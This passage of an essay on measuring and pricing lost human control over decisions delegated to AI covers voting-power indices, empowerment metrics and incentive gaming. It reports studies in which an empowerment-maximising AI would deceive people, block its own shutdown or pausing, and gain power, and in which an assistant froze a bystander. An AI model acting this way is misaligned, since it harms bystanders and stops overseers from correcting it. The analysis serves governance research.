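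Sensitivity can also capture agenda control. For example, an AI system might write a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal on commuter parking that four of five councillors must accept. Commuters currently have no spaces, and the system aims to give them 60 percent. A councillor who would like 20 percent will accept anything up to 40, since 40 is no further from her ideal than zero. If she is the second most reluctant of the five, the system needs her vote and proposes 40. If she came to want 25, it would propose 50. Her power is 2 because the outcome moves twice as far as her wishes. The system's own power is zero here, because it would still propose 40 if it aimed for 70. But if she had wanted 35 percent, she would have accepted up to 70. The system would then get its 60 percent, its power would be 1, and hers would be zero.

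Napel and Widgrén average over all positions in a case with the same structure, treating every position as equally likely. The proposer's power is 0.625 and each voter's is 0.15. A proposer without a vote would score zero on a standard index, but it has more than four times the influence of any voter. The five voters acting together have slightly more, at 0.75.

When the options are a library, a road and a sports centre, the outcome can't move by a little or a lot, as a percentage can. For such choices, Kurz, Mayer and Napel (2019), in *Influence in Weighted Committees*, score each member by how often the winner changes when her ranking of the options is replaced at random with a different one. With three options, even a dictator scores only 0.8, because one of the five other possible rankings just swaps her second and third choices, which doesn't affect the winner. Kurz and colleagues divide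 everyone's score by the dictator's. If three councillors each vote for one of the three projects and ties go to the first in alphabetical order, each councillor has about 52 percent of a dictator's influence.

These calculations assume that people vote honestly and that every ranking is equally likely, which Kurz and colleagues acknowledge has little empirical support. The outcome can also depend on the voting method. In their example of a hiring committee with 14 members and five candidates, five common methods can produce five different winners from the same preferences.

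### Menus of outcomes

Basteck and Lojkine measure influence by a person's menu, which is the set of outcomes she can bring about by changing the preferences she reports while everyone else's reports stay the same. If the rule φ turns all the reports into an outcome, Rᵢ is person i's report and R₋ᵢ is everyone else's, her menu is

Mᵢ = {φ(Rᵢ, R₋ᵢ) : every Rᵢ she could report}

In a yes-or-no vote, a member's menu contains both results if she is pivotal and one if she isn't, so its average size is 1 plus the probability that she is pivotal. Voting power is therefore a special case of menu size. On the 11-seat council, an independent member's menu averages 1.246 outcomes without a bloc and 1.031 with an AI bloc of five.

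Menus also let us separate a person's freedom, meaning her influence on what happens to her, from her power over others. Suppose three traders choose pitches at the town's market in a fixed order. The second and third both like the fountain best, then the corner, then the back. The first trader can have any of the three pitches, so her own menu has three outcomes. The second takes the fountain if it is free and the corner if it is not, so the first trader's menu for the second has two outcomes. The third has no choice and takes the pitch that is left.

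Basteck and Lojkine also show that, under a mild condition on preferences, one rule never leaves a person with a worse outcome than another if and only if it gives her at least as large a menu, whatever other people want. A smaller menu therefore leaves her worse off under at least one combination of her preferences and other people's.

These results apply only to rules under which no one can gain by misstating what they want. In an ordinary election with three candidates, someone whose favorite has no chance may do better by voting for her second choice. We can then learn little from the effect of changing her ballot about what would happen if her wishes changed. Basteck and Lojkine cite an argument by the economist Itai Sher that measures based on being pivotal overstate people's freedom under rules that reward this kind of voting. The restriction keeps the theory simple but excludes most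 bargaining and many elections. It would probably also exclude the town's benefit claims, since applicants can gain by exaggerating their hardship.

### Does American policy respond to average citizens?

*Testing Theories of American Politics* (Gilens and Page, 2014) is the best-known attempt to measure responsiveness for a whole society. Gilens and Page used 1,779 questions from national surveys between 1981 and 2002, each asking whether people favored a particular change in federal policy. For each proposed change, they estimated support among Americans at the median income and at the 90th percentile, which was a household income of about $146,000 in 2012 dollars. They also measured how many powerful interest groups were for or against the change, and checked whether the government adopted it within four years.

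Their main regression has the form

policy change = a + b₁(average citizens) + b₂(affluent citizens) + b₃(interest groups)

Each b is an estimate of one group's influence with the other two groups' positions held constant. The table compares these estimates with the results for each group on its own.

| Group | Coefficient on its own | Coefficient with all three groups included |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
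| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Interest groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Gilens and Page found that when other groups were neutral, the chance of a policy change was about 30 percent whether few or many average citizens supported it. The chance rose from 18 to 45 percent when support among affluent citizens rose from one in five to four in five. They concluded that average citizens have little or no independent influence on policy.

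Average and affluent Americans usually want the same things, however, so it is hard to separate their influence. The correlation between their preferences was 0.94 in the raw data and 0.78 after correcting for survey error. Bashir (2015), in *Testing Inferences about American Politics*, simulated data with the same correlation and a known amount of influence for each group. When the true coefficient for average citizens was about 0.4, more than half that of the affluent, the method's estimate was practically zero in over 20 percent of trials. Bashir also found that when the two groups disagreed, average citizens got their way about as often as affluent ones.

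Gilens and Page had already answered part of this criticism. They accepted that average citizens often get the policies they want, but argued that this can happen without any influence if affluent citizens want the same policies. Gilens's 2015 reply to another critic, Peter Enns, was titled "The Insufficiency of 'Democracy by Coincidence'". The same argument weakens Bashir's finding about disagreements. The government left policy unchanged in two-thirds of the 1,779 cases, and average citizens were more likely than affluent ones to prefer no change, so they could have won many disputes by default. But the argument doesn't answer the problem raised by the simulations, which is that if two groups nearly always agree, researchers may be unable to tell from a regression which group the government is responding to.

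A town that used this method on its AI systems would have the same problem. If an AI adviser were as good at guessing the majority's view as Dahl's chameleon senator, its recommendations would nearly always match what the townspeople wanted. The town could only tell whether its council was following the adviser or the townspeople by looking at cases where the two disagreed, and there would be very few of those.

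### Control in bits

Researchers who design AI agents can avoid this problem in simulations, where they can change what someone does and watch the result. Many of them use a measure called empowerment, which Klyubin and colleagues introduced in 2005. It is roughly the number of distinguishable results a person can choose between, expressed in bits. Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, write it as the maximum of

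I(A; S) = Σ p(a) p(s|a) log₂[p(s|a) / p(s)]

over all the ways in which she might choose her actions. Here a is an action, s is a resulting state of the world, and I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, or how much someone could learn about the result by knowing the action.

If the council can give four instructions and each reliably leads to a different parking rule, its empowerment is log₂4, or 2 bits. If two instructions have the same effect, its empowerment falls to log₂3, about 1.58 bits. Under the fixed system, it is zero. The formula also applies when responses are unreliable. In the earlier example, where a public vote raised the chance of admitting commuters from 5 to 85 percent, the townspeople's empowerment over that rule is about 0.55 bits.

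Empowerment doesn't depend on whether the results are the ones people asked for. A system that always did the opposite of what a majority voted for would give the town 1 bit of empowerment, the same as a system that always followed the vote. People could still get their way by voting against what they wanted, but only if they knew how the system worked.

Alexander Turner and colleagues proposed a different measure, POWER, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. POWER is how well an agent could do from its present position if it acted perfectly, averaged over many possible goals. Suppose each possible parking rule has a random value between 0 and 1, and the town always picks the best rule available. On average it gets 0.5 with one rule, 0.67 with two and 0.8 with four. Each additional option raises the average, but by less than the one before.

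Both measures depend on which results we treat as different. If officials could print permits in 16 shades of blue and we counted each shade as a separate result, the town would gain 4 bits of empowerment. Basteck and Lojkine partly avoid this problem by treating two outcomes as the same for a person if she would be indifferent between them under any preferences she might have.

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* recommends trying formal measures like these, but points out that someone who receives a remote control to the universe, with no explanation of the buttons, isn't particularly empowered. If eight buttons have eight different effects, the empowerment measure gives her 3 bits whether or not she knows what each button does. POWER has the same weakness, since it assumes that she acts perfectly. A council whose software has hundreds of settings that no councillor understands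 would score very well on both measures.

### A proposed objective for AI systems

Heitzig and Potham's own measure deals with this objection by including a model of how people actually behave. For each goal a person might have, they estimate C, the probability that she attains it given her knowledge and likely mistakes, with a discount for delay. Her power is then

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum is over all her possible goals and ζ, which they suggest setting at 2, rewards reliability. Two goals that she is certain to attain give her 1 bit, while four goals that she would attain half the time give her none. Ignoring the discount, someone who understands the remote control has log₂9, or 3.17 bits, because she can attain eight new states and already has the present one. If she has to guess, her chance of attaining any particular new state is one in eight, and her power falls to 0.17 bits.

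To combine the power of several people, they use

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI)

where the sum is over people and a larger ξ gives more protection to those with the least power. If ξ is 1 and two people have 2 bits each, P is 1. If one person has all 4 bits and the other has none, P is about −0.09. With ξ at 2, no increase in the power of three people who have 1 bit each could compensate for taking a fourth person's only bit.

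Finally, they add up power over time and average over possible futures:

L = −log₂ E[(Σ γᵗ 2^(−ηPₜ))^ρ]

Pₜ is the value of P at time t, γ gives less weight to later times, and η and ρ penalize periods and futures in which people have very little power. An AI system with this objective would favor actions that lead to a higher L but would not maximize L, because its model of the world could be wrong and the formula may leave out something important about power.

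Heitzig and Potham derive most of these formulas from axioms. For example, the logarithm in the formula for I follows partly from the requirement that a person's power in two unrelated areas add up. They made other choices, such as the simple discount for delay, for pragmatic reasons. They chose strong protection for people with little power because disempowerment was their main worry.

In simple theoretical cases, they find that such a system would offer people a manageable number of options, ask for confirmation before carrying out some orders, and commit to predictable behavior. They also expect less welcome effects. The system might give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them cooperate. It would usually prevent people from destroying it, and sometimes from pausing it, because they would lose its help. It might also gain more power than it gave to people, for instance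 by making discoveries that only it could understand.

Heitzig and Potham say it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable, since they occur only when they raise total human power as L measures it. That seems too generous if control includes being able to take a decision back. People who can attain many goals only with the help of a system they can't shut down have a lot of influence but not much control. Heitzig and Potham suggest reducing dependence by having the system assume a small chance that it will later start acting at random or even against people's power.

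### When help for one person harms another

An assistant that empowers its user may take options away from someone else. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2025) tests this in a simulated five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. A user and a bystander each try to reach their own target squares, and an AI assistant learns to help the user by moving boxes. The assistant either maximizes the user's empowerment or infers the user's goal and helps achieve it. The paper then compares the bystander's empowerment over the next three steps with what it would have been if the assistant had acted at random.

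They generated 100 layouts for each of four kinds of assistant. The table shows the percentage of layouts in which the bystander lost empowerment.

| What the assistant can do | Assistant maximizes user's empowerment | Assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43 | 49 |
| Push and pull nearby boxes | 56 | 61 |
| Move any box | 31 | 58 |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27 | 96 |

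A more capable assistant wasn't always worse for the bystander. When the assistant could freeze her, its objective made an enormous difference. Yang and colleagues suspect that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and froze her to stop it. The other assistant already assumed she would move randomly when it calculated the user's empowerment, so it had less reason to stop her.

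A further test used an assistant trained to maximize the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. In 106 layouts where the assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander, the new one increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 percent and made no significant difference in the rest. However, the user reached fewer targets with the new assistant.

This is the kind of harm that a per-act price is supposed to cover, but the size of the loss depends on what the assistant is compared with. In one layout, the bystander started trapped in a corner behind a box, and the assistant left her there because freeing her didn't help the user. She had less empowerment than she would have had with a random assistant, which might have moved the box by accident, but no less than she would have had with no assistant.

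### Could any of these measures price one delegation?

To charge for one delegation, the town would have to know how responsive its decisions would have been without it. Part of this comparison is fairly easy for software. The town could run a copy of its benefit software on last year's 1,000 claims under a new rule the council is considering. If the rule ought to change 200 decisions and the copy changes 180 of them, the software's responsiveness is 0.9. If officials given the same rule would have changed only 140, delegating to the software has made benefit decisions more responsive, and the charge should be negative.

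But that test covers only the council's instructions. It doesn't show whether the council follows the townspeople's wishes, or whether the company that owns the software could stop it from following the council's instructions. Including these would require modeling the town's politics as well as its software.

The effect of one delegation is also probably too small to observe. Suppose a delegation reduced the effect of a public vote on the outcome from 0.80 to 0.79. To have even odds of detecting that drop at the usual 95 percent confidence level, the town would need to observe more than 50,000 decisions, half before the delegation and half after, but the council votes on the rules only once a year.

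Climate scientists can't observe the warming from one ton of carbon dioxide either, but they can calculate it from the total because warming rises almost linearly with emissions. Responsiveness may fall much less evenly. Suppose three officials still know how to process benefit claims by hand, and the town needs only one of them to overrule its software. Replacing the first two would leave responsiveness at 0.8, and replacing the third would reduce it to zero. Dividing the loss equally would assign 0.27 to each replacement, but the town could assign that amount when it replaced the first official only if it already knew that the third replacement would be the last.

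## How would each unit behave once a price was attached to it?

So far, nobody in the town has had a reason to distort its figures, but a charge on delegation would give every office a reason to lower its own figures. A tax on the carbon in coal works because the simplest way to pay less is to burn less coal. An office could likewise pay less by giving work back to people, but changing how its records describe the work would often be cheaper.

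### Four ways to lower the bill

At three euros per delegated decision, the 95,000 parking permits cost 285,000 euros a year. The permit office could instead ask its AI system to write one detailed rule about who gets a permit, and have an ordinary program apply it. That would count as one AI decision and cost three euros. Councillors might regain some control if they wrote the rule, but if the AI system wrote it, people would have lost the choice that matters most. The count is the same in both cases, while a charge on money could still cover the 4.75 million euros that the rule allocates.

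Canada's rules for automated decisions in federal departments deal with part of this problem. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* exempts software that applies straightforward criteria set in law, such as a minimum age of 18, but not software that applies criteria officials developed using their own judgment. This distinction is sensible, but if the town copied it, an office could escape the charge by having the council enact the criteria as a by-law, which an AI system might have drafted.

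A flat charge per euro gives an office no reason to split a contract, but an exemption for small sums does. If AI may award contracts of up to 20,000 euros without a charge or a signature, an office can split a contract for 5 million euros into 250 parts and leave them all to AI. Under a charge per decision, the same office would pay for 250 decisions instead of one, so it would prefer to bundle its purchases.

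A third response is to have an official sign what the software decides, which lowers both the count and AI's share. Signing all 95,000 permits at ten seconds each takes about 264 hours. If an official's time costs 30 euros an hour, the town spends about 7,900 euros to avoid a charge of 285,000 euros.

*Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a Dutch document on automated decisions, cites EU guidance that an organization "cannot avoid the Article 22 provisions by fabricating human involvement". Canada's directive also covers systems that only advise the official who decides. If the town charged for every decision that AI influenced, an official who studied each file for 20 minutes would pay as much as one who signed without looking. The town could offer a discount for real review, but it would have to test reviewers with planted errors to know who had earned it. Anthropic warns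 against requiring people to approve every action an AI agent takes, since this creates friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

An AI maker can lower its measured share of voting power by registering one system under several names. When one AI system holds five of the 11 council seats, its normalised Banzhaf power is 83.8 percent. If its maker registers it as five different systems, the town would calculate 9.1 percent for each, or 45.5 percent altogether. At 1,000 euros per percentage point, the new names would cut the charge by about 38,000 euros without changing any votes. The town could give all five systems the same questions and look for shared mistakes, as Kohli did with nine judges. A maker who expected the test could evade it by making the systems disagree about questions that hardly matter.

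### Contracts just below the line

Governments already have this kind of trouble with public contracts. Palguta and Pertold (2017), in *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, studied a Czech reform that let public bodies choose which companies could compete for contracts valued below new thresholds. Contracts for construction and services clustered just below the thresholds, as did contracts for goods, to a lesser degree. Without manipulation, the number of contracts should change smoothly from one value to the next.

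In *Contract Shifting vs. Contract Splitting in Public Procurement*, Ivars and Olave Cruz (2025) found that officials in Colombia got below a threshold in two ways. Some reduced the value of a contract, while others divided it into several. If the town exempted small sums from a charge on delegated money, the first response would at least slightly reduce the amount AI allocated. The second would leave AI allocating just as much, but less of it would be charged.

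Manipulation doesn't always produce worse results. Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found Italian public works contracts clustering below thresholds, but only in administrations led by appointed rather than elected officials. The manipulation reduced the number of bidders, yet the projects finished sooner, with shorter delays and smaller cost overruns. When a reform moved the threshold, manipulation fell and results got worse. Some officials were apparently avoiding a rule that suited their projects badly. Even so, the recorded values would have been a misleading measure of how much discretion officials had.

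These cases show a risk of using money as the unit, especially with thresholds or spending limits. The town could remove the threshold and charge for every euro, but it would then have to bill for parking permits too. It could also total each supplier's awards for the year before applying the limit, which would stop the simplest kind of splitting.

### When the waste was worth more than the product

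Factories that make the refrigerant HCFC-22 also produce a waste gas, HFC-23. Under the Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), a United Nations scheme, factories in developing countries could destroy the gas to earn credits, each representing one ton of carbon dioxide, and sell them to industrialized countries. The equivalence factor for HFC-23 was 11,700, so destroying one ton earned 11,700 credits.

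According to Carbon Pulse's *HFC-23 CDM projects may not be that bad after all, study suggests*, destroying HFC-23 cost less than one euro per credit, while credits peaked above 24 euros in 2008. At that price, a factory could spend less than 11,700 euros destroying a ton and sell the credits for about 281,000 euros. Nineteen of these projects received over 540 million credits, around a third of all the scheme had issued. Carbon Market Watch, which campaigned against the credits, put the profits at up to five times those from selling the refrigerant in *HFC-23 Offsets in the Context of the EU Emissions Trading Scheme* (2010).

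Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that the factories produced significantly less HFC-23 when they could not claim credits than when they could. The scheme had safeguards against deliberate overproduction, but Calel (2011), in a comment of the same title, took Schneider's evidence to show that they had failed. Carbon Market Watch (2011) reported that the scheme's board suspended the crediting method in 2010.

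Schneider and Kollmuss (2015) showed in *Perverse effects of carbon markets on HFC-23 and SF6 abatement projects* that a related scheme had the same problem in Russia. Waste gases rose dramatically at two chemical plants between 2008, when they began to earn credits, and 2013, according to Scientific American's *Carbon-Credits Scheme Linked to Increased Production of Greenhouse Gases*. Physics Today's *Loophole exploited in carbon-credit facilities* (2015) notes that the plants' main production did not rise to match, which makes higher sales an unlikely explanation. Carbon Pulse's *Three-quarters of JI offsets unlikely to have led to GHG cuts* reports that three large Russian projects had removed safeguards from their project documents in 2011.

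The total damage to the climate is less certain. Carbon Pulse describes a later estimate for the CDM in which some projects received too many credits and others too few, so the errors may have cancelled out. Even if they did, the incentive still rewarded factories that raised production in 2001–2004, the years used to set their baselines.

The problem was that people were paid to remove a gas they could cheaply make more of, even though the factor of 11,700 may have been a fair estimate of how much heat it traps. The town would create the same problem if it paid offices for taking decisions back from AI. An office could delegate 1,000 trivial choices in January and collect the payment for reclaiming them in February. Schneider proposed an ambitious benchmark for the emissions that earned credits, so that extra waste would bring no extra money. The town could similarly pay only for decisions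 that people had made before the scheme began.

Weighted units call for the most caution, because one large factor can make a small manipulation very profitable. An office can also lower AI's measured share of decisions by inventing trivial decisions for people to make. Responsiveness depends on a baseline that an office can manipulate. If the town paid offices whose software followed instructions better than their officials had, an office could profit by making its officials look slow before it installed the software.

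### What an AI system can know when it acts

If the charge is meant to guide the AI system itself, the system should weigh the lost control before it accepts a task. The request and whatever the system can look up provide enough information to measure that loss in some units but not in others.

| Unit | What the system may see | What it would still need to know |
|---|---|---|
| Number of delegated decisions | The kind of decision | Whether this is a whole decision or one step in a larger one |
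| Money at stake | The budget | How much better the best option is than the worst |
| AI's share of decisions | That it would be making one more | How many decisions people and AI make in total |
| Voting power | The voting rule and the seat it would fill | How many other seats follow the same model |
| Responsiveness | Its instructions | What people would have done without it, and whether the instructions reflect what the public wants |

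AI companies can't fill in all of these gaps. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades that Claude ordered for customers went through, or whether a person checked its work afterwards. When Claude classified one of its own tool calls as involving no person, it was nearly always right, but it sometimes classified a call as involving a person when there was none. If AI systems charged less for calls they classified as involving a person, they would tend to charge too little.

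Whoever sets the price can take society's totals into account, as with carbon, so an AI system has less need to know them. The town could publish a charge for each kind of decision, or the total number of decisions needed to calculate a share. The system would then only need to recognize which kind of decision it faces.

Published prices don't work as well for voting power, because the effect of delegating a seat depends on who else has done it. Suppose six councillors ask six copies of one model to take over their votes on the same evening, and each copy calculates the effect as if its seat were the first to be delegated. By the absolute index, each estimate would be 24.6 percentage points, and the total would be about 148, although the bloc's power can't exceed 100. By the Shapley-Shubik index, each estimate would be 9.1 points, and the total would be about 55, although the bloc would decide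 every vote. A public register of delegated seats would help if the councillors acted one after another, but not if they acted at the same time.

Each copy knows that if it would accept a request like this, the others probably would too. It could therefore consider what would happen if every councillor's assistant gave the same answer, and see that the copies would together control the council. It would still have to guess how many councillors were making the request.

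### Axles and questionnaires

A weighted unit gives more weight to acts that do more harm. Road engineers have a good one, based on the finding that the damage an axle does to a road rises with roughly the fourth power of its load. A 10-ton axle therefore does about 2⁴ = 16 times as much damage as a 5-ton axle. Engineers measured this in the AASHO Road Test by running trucks with known loads around test tracks in Illinois from 1958 to 1960 and recording how the pavement deteriorated. The exponent varies with the type of road and damage, and a thawing road is damaged more easily, but the rule is good enough for adding up the damage from very different vehicles.

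The axle-load unit also works well with a price attached. Because the unit weights each axle load by the damage caused, a haulier who spreads 10 tons over two axles instead of one cuts both the charge and the damage to about an eighth, which is what the road authority wants. By contrast, splitting a contract lowers the charge without giving anyone more control.

For automated decisions, the closest equivalent is Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a compulsory questionnaire for federal departments. According to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (May 2026), 65 questions about risk carry up to 169 points, and 41 about safeguards carry up to 77. If a system earns at least 80 percent of the points for safeguards, the department deducts 15 percent from its risk score. The result, as a percentage, puts the system in one of four levels.

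The government amended the accompanying directive in June 2025. The table lists the main duties from the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the draft of that amendment.

| Level | Score | Outside experts who review the system | Who may make the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I, little or no impact | 0–25% | None | The system | Assistant deputy minister |
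| II, moderate | 26–50% | At least one | The system | Assistant deputy minister |
| III, high | 51–75% | At least one | A person | Deputy head of the department |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | At least two | A person | Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* had the same requirements for experts and human decisions, and required no special approval for the first two levels.

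The scoring also has a threshold that departments could exploit. A system with 90 risk points scores 53 percent, which is Level III. It stays there with 61 points for safeguards, but a 62nd point triggers the deduction, which lowers its score to 45 percent and moves it to Level II, where no person has to make the final decision. Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know the answer to a question. That rule may be practical for a planning tool, but if money depended on the score, departments would have a reason not to look for the answer.

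The points also measure something broader than lost control. Questions about data can add 55 points and questions about impact 52, while the one question about the kind of decision can add only eight. That weighting makes sense for protecting the people whose files a department handles. But the directive doesn't cover systems that support policy decisions, so the town's vote on the rules would have no level. The scoring also changes over time. An earlier version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions and 126 points, and the officials in charge call the assessment a work in progress, according to the World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*.

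### From levels to factors

Level III is worse than Level I, but the questionnaire doesn't show whether it is three times as bad or a hundred times. Suppose the town's permits are Level I, its contracts Level II and its benefit claims Level III. With weights of 1, 2 and 3, the delegated decisions total 98,010 units, and benefit claims make up 3 percent of them. Weights of 1, 10 and 100 keep the levels in the same order, but the total rises to 195,050 units and benefit claims make up 51 percent.

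To choose between them, researchers would need something like the road test. They could randomly assign comparable offices to delegate tasks of different levels or none, order them all to take the work back a year later, and record how often they failed to carry out the council's instructions. Suppose the failure rate was 2 percent for offices that had delegated nothing, 3 percent for those that had delegated a Level I task, and 12 percent for those that had delegated a Level III task. Delegation would have added one percentage point at Level I and ten at Level III, so the factor would be 10.

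The researchers would then have to check that the factors add up. If they do, an office that had delegated both tasks should fail in 13 percent of cases. If it failed in 30 percent, the two delegations made each other worse, and no fixed weights would give the right total. The researchers would also have to repeat the test in towns where AI already handled complaints, because separability requires the factor to stay the same there.

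Even a successful experiment would cover only losses of control that people can reverse. The engineers in Illinois could wear out a road and build another, but nobody should test what happens when a society permanently loses the ability to take its decisions back. Factors for the most serious delegations would therefore have to come from extrapolation or argument.

### One weighted unit or several gauges?

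With a single weighted unit, an office could compare any two delegations, the town could set one price, and a council that could take back only one service would know which to choose. But offices could also trade one kind of control for another. If a benefit claim counted as 100 units and the vote on the rules as 1,000, the town could give AI the vote, take back ten claims and report no loss of human control.

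With several gauges, the town could set a separate limit for each: no delegated votes on the rules, no more than 1,000 benefit claims, and no AI award above 20,000 euros. No number of reclaimed parking permits would then make up for losing the vote. A mistake in one gauge would also do less damage than a mistake in a single gauge used for everything. Under the CDM, a single factor helped one waste gas earn a third of the credits.

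Separate gauges also have drawbacks. Offices can cluster below each limit, and a council choosing between reclaiming permits and reclaiming benefit claims will still weigh one against the other, even if it never writes the weights down. Several gauges still seem safer until someone has measured the factors. The town could charge for delegated benefit claims without putting a price on the vote on the rules.
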